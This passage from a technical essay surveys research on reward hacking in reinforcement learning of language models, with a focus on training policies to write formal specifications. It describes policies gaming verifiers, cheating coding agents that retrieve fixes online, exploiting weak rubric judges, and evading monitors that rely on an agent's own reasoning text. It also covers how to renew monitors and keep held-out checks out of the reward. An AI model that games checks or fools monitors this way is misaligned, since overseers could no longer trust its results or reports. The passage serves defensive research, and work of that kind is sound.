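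*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) is closer to the worked model. It measured a trained verifier's accuracy on a synthetic sequence task, using outputs from the starting policy and from a policy trained against the verifier. Accuracy was poor on the trained policy's outputs.

How long a check stays informative depends on four questions:

- Does it enter the reward?
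- Can it be wrong in the policy's favour?
- Can the policy influence it or learn what it looks for?
- Does anyone renew it?

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from mathematics, puzzles, medical answers and ordinary code. None of the new experiments below trained a policy to write formal specifications.

### Why training logs cannot reveal the reward's own errors

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied training in which an automatic check accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Two versions of the same run, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong, would receive identical rewards from the check, so the policy would learn the same things and the logs would be identical. No monitor that relies only on those logs can distinguish the two runs, however much the trainer records. Signals such as falling length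 can still raise suspicion, but only because the trainer has some outside idea of what a good answer looks like.

They also derive the condition under which wrong answers become a larger share of accepted ones. Let G be the correct answers, H the wrong answers that the check accepts, and N the rejected ones. Let s be the direction in which a change to the policy's weights raises a group's log-probability fastest, and let q be the wrong share of accepted answers. The share grows when

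(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and grows with q, so wrong answers make further wrong answers more likely. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted answers over correct ones. This could easily happen with contracts. If simpler contracts are more likely to verify, learning to write them helps the policy at first, but simplifying them further produces weak contracts.

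The outcome therefore depends on what share of accepted answers is wrong at the start. In a small simulation, correctness improved when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

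In other runs, the researchers gave the trainer the true verdict on some or all of the accepted answers. The training update made the known wrong answers less likely, but left out any part of that change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate rose. Correctness reached 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a random quarter audited.

Partial auditing helped a lot there, but it would be harder with contracts. The audits in the experiment were always right, and copying the hint was an obvious, repeated error that a small sample could represent. People also take much longer to judge a contract. If half of the 1,024 contracts in a training step verify, auditing a quarter of those means reading 128 contracts, which takes 15 to 32 hours at 7 to 15 minutes each. The assumption that the check accepts every correct answer also fails for verified code, because the policy often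 can't prove a good contract. This adds the proof-difficulty pressure from the worked model to those in the formula.

### How errors in the policy's favour grow

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong check in otherwise identical training runs. The policy answered medical and scientific questions, and a model decided which items on a list of criteria, or *rubric*, each answer met. Three frontier models from different companies judged the same answers separately, and their verdicts were not part of the reward.

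Every 25 training iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit. They measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three outside judges rejected:

| Model that gave the reward | Criteria wrongly credited before training, medical | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
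| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A check that wrongly credited about a tenth of the criteria on the untrained policy's answers was wrong about most of what the policy later learned. The mix of errors hardly changed during training. The policy produced more answers that exploited the weak check's existing kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for half of a two-part requirement. This resembles the worked model, where training multiplies existing kinds of fault.

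The stronger check was far better, but it could not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three outside judges used the rubric to compare medical answers, they preferred the policy trained with the stronger check to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

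A reward for specification strength has the same imbalance when nothing penalises clauses that exclude correct outputs. The experiment transfers less directly, because its judges assessed prose and the models on its reference panel may share blind spots. Each setup also had only one training run.

### Which gaps to close first

Counting a check's errors does not show which ones training will amplify. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the check's overall error rate the same.

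At the start, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. Under GRPO, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer earned reward on all of them. Because the problems share the model's weights, rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others, and rewarding it makes it more likely. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the share no longer depended on how many problems a wrong answer earned reward on.

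They then compared two repairs that removed equally many errors. Removing the wrong answer that was accepted everywhere left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered wrong answers left it with 90.9%. With a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The check's reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so it did not reveal the lower accuracy.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model was not a safe substitute for a repair. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it interfered with ordinary training that would have suppressed those errors.

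For contracts, this suggests first closing the gaps that a model can exploit on many tasks. An undetected equivalent of `ensures true` works on almost any task, and requiring only that the result not be negative works on many tasks that return a number. Forgetting to forbid duplicates in one list-processing task helps the model only on that task. Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis for larger language models. In their experiment, a shared error was the same string each time, whereas weak contracts can share a flaw but look quite different.

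### When the policy supplies the evidence

A policy can influence a judge through its explanations as well as its answers. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) examined detectors that read records of agents working at a terminal. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, model judges caught 62% of cheating when they could see the agent's written reasoning, and 44% when they saw only its commands and their results.

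The catch rate of the researchers' own small detector fell from 83% to 9% when they removed the agent's text. A version trained without that text caught 23%, so the commands contained some evidence, but much less. Nobody trained an agent against these detectors, so the results show how much a detector depends on text that an agent could change, but not how quickly training would teach an agent to change it.

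*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a policy that learned to raise its scores for web pages by writing longer and longer code. This worked because the judges looked at the code and at still images of the page. A judge that assessed recordings of the page in use did not have this problem. For contracts, this favours critics that have to produce counterexamples.

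*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tests a check that removes the reward for a whole class of shortcuts. A model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and writes a logical rule to explain the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right answer for those trains, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passes.

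The stricter verifier renames the trains but leaves their features unchanged, so a rule based on those features still works and a list of the old names fails. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one with each verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept growing. With the stricter one, it stayed near zero.

Shortcuts were also more common at higher reasoning settings and on harder tasks. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, there were 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. A check that looks safe with a small model or easy tasks may therefore fail later.

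The comparison covers one benchmark and one pair of training runs. For contracts, renaming would expose a specification that depends on particular names, but not a missing clause. For example, a contract for Max that only requires that no element be larger than the result stays weak however its variables are renamed.

A closer equivalent is to change the test inputs. A policy that has seen the example [3,1,4,1,5] could write a contract that requires the result 5 for that array and nothing for any other. Testing the contract on new arrays would reveal this. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, similarly grades agents partly on altered versions of public tests, with expected outputs the agents have never seen.

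### Renewing a critic or monitor

*The Verification Horizon* argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its main experiment used a monitor to check records of coding agents for cheating, such as finding the original fix online. Agents retrieved a solution in 4.3% of training attempts, even though the developers had removed future commits from the code history and blocked network access where a task did not need it. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

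The renewal procedure had four steps:

1. After each training interval, sample attempts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor.
2. Have a reviewing agent look for new shortcuts.
3. Add recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.
4. Use the updated monitor to penalise shortcuts in the next interval.

Averaged over three software benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests and also triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a trainer who watched only the tests would have thought the monitor made the model worse.

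These figures probably understate the remaining cheating, because they come from the same monitor that shaped the training. A policy that found an unlisted shortcut would count as clean. The experiment compared a renewed monitor with no monitor, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from renewal. It also doesn't establish that every fixed reward must fail. The renaming check stayed fixed during training and kept the gap near zero, though only for one kind of shortcut and over one run.

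The worked model gives a rough idea of how often to renew. If each renewal catches a share c of the weak contracts then in circulation, and k rounds pass between renewals, each cycle multiplies the odds of weakness by

3ᵏ × (1 − c)

With c at 95%, renewing the check every two rounds controls weak contracts, but renewing it every three does not. If each renewed check catches only half of the current faults, even renewing every round is too slow. These results depend on the proof rates, so the trainer should measure the decline in the check's catch rate directly. Auditors can take a random sample of current contracts, including ones that failed the check, identify the weak ones, and calculate the share of those that the check caught. A fall in that share is a reason to renew the check, even if its score on an old test set hasn't changed.

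Retraining a critic of contracts requires examples of recent faults, good contracts to guard against false alarms, and someone other than the critic to decide which contracts are faulty. Without that outside judgment, the critic can just learn to object more persuasively, as happened in the debate experiments.

Renewing the check also causes more false rejections as rules accumulate. If each new rule wrongly rejects 0.5% of good contracts, independently of the others, 40 rules will together reject about 18% of them. The trainer should remove rules that no longer catch anything, but keep the contracts that prompted them as tests in case the fault returns. Rewards from different versions of the check aren't comparable, so the trainer also has to rescore saved outputs from earlier checkpoints after each renewal.

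### The defences under training pressure

The table applies the four questions to each defence, assuming the trainer follows the procedures described earlier, such as giving no reward when a solver returns "unknown".

| Defence | In the reward? | Can it be wrong in the policy's favour? | Can the policy influence or learn it? | What needs renewing? | How well it should last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
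| Separate writer and prover | No, it limits what the reward can change | Yes, if both misread the request | Through leaked pass rates or retries | Tests for leaks | Well, but it doesn't measure quality |
| Frozen specification | Yes | Hardly, if the comparison includes helpers; more easily for banned constructs | Yes, if it can read the audit's replies | The list of banned constructs | Very well against edits, not at all against existing weaknesses |
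| Strength reward | Yes | Yes, it can pay for excess clauses or accept a weak reference | Yes, through repeated scoring | Altered outputs and references | Poorly if the tests never change |
| Solver checks | Usually | Rarely on vacuity, often on intent | By writing queries that are hard to solve | Default outputs and disguised test cases | Well for vacuity, less well for subtler weakness |
| Critic that gives opinions | Usually | Yes | Yes, through comments and style | The critic and its test cases | Poorly without renewal |
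| Critic that builds counterexamples | Usually | Yes, when it finds nothing | By hiding faults where it doesn't search | Its methods of attack | Confirmed faults stay valid, but silence means less over time |
| Held-out specifications and tests | No | Yes, if they contain mistakes or gaps | Only through the trainer's decisions | The tasks | Well, with slow wear |
| Manual audits | No, unless their labels train the policy | Yes, people miss faults | Through a misleading style or comments | Samples, known faults and auditors' training | Well, but they detect only large changes |

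Tan's first Dafny run shows why an exact check can stay reliable during training while the reward is still misleading. The comparison of clauses worked as intended, and the verifier, which was called an estimated 199,662 times, checked programs against the contracts it received. By the final checkpoint, the mean reward was 0.752 on training tasks and 0.539 on held-out ones, but the policy was exploiting weak contracts, which neither check was designed to detect. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the policy wrote the weak contracts itself, and the verifier was just as correct to accept programs that met them.

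Separation makes an imperfect check more useful by reducing the pressure that causes the decline in the worked model, but it catches no faults itself.

A solver's proof that a contract is vacuous remains correct however long training continues, and so does a counterexample that someone has confirmed against the request. But a pass becomes weaker evidence that the specification is sound. As with the audit in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, fewer detections may mean that there are fewer faults or that the faults are harder to detect.

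### Keeping some checks out of the reward

If the trainer adds every good measurement to the reward, no independent measurement remains to show whether the reward still works. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with the weak check, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

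A held-out check is more useful if it measures quality in a different way from the reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents visible tests of individual features and holds back tests that combine those features. Someone training a model to write specifications could do the same by rewarding specifications that reject wrong outputs from single methods, and using the held-out check to test whether larger programs can rely on those specifications.

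If a check is kept out of training, the policy also can't learn from it. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, a trainer who only observed the audits would have known that almost every answer was wrong. Using the audits in training raised correctness to over 95%. Withholding all the reliable labels from training can therefore leave a policy with a fault that the trainer already knows how to correct.

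Before anyone reads the labels, the trainer can randomly split them by task, using one set as corrections for training or for a new critic and the rest only to measure the result. But if half the audited contracts go to training, the margin of error on the measured fault rate becomes about 1.4 times as wide, unless the trainer doubles the number of audits.

Some cheaper signals can help a trainer decide when to spend that money. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the outside judges' scores peaked. The measurement needs no outside judge, though the policy still has to generate ten answers per prompt. A trainer could try it with a list of requirements in place of the rubric, but as of December 2026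 nobody seems to have tested it on specifications. The gap should also stay out of the reward, because a policy could close it by ignoring the list.
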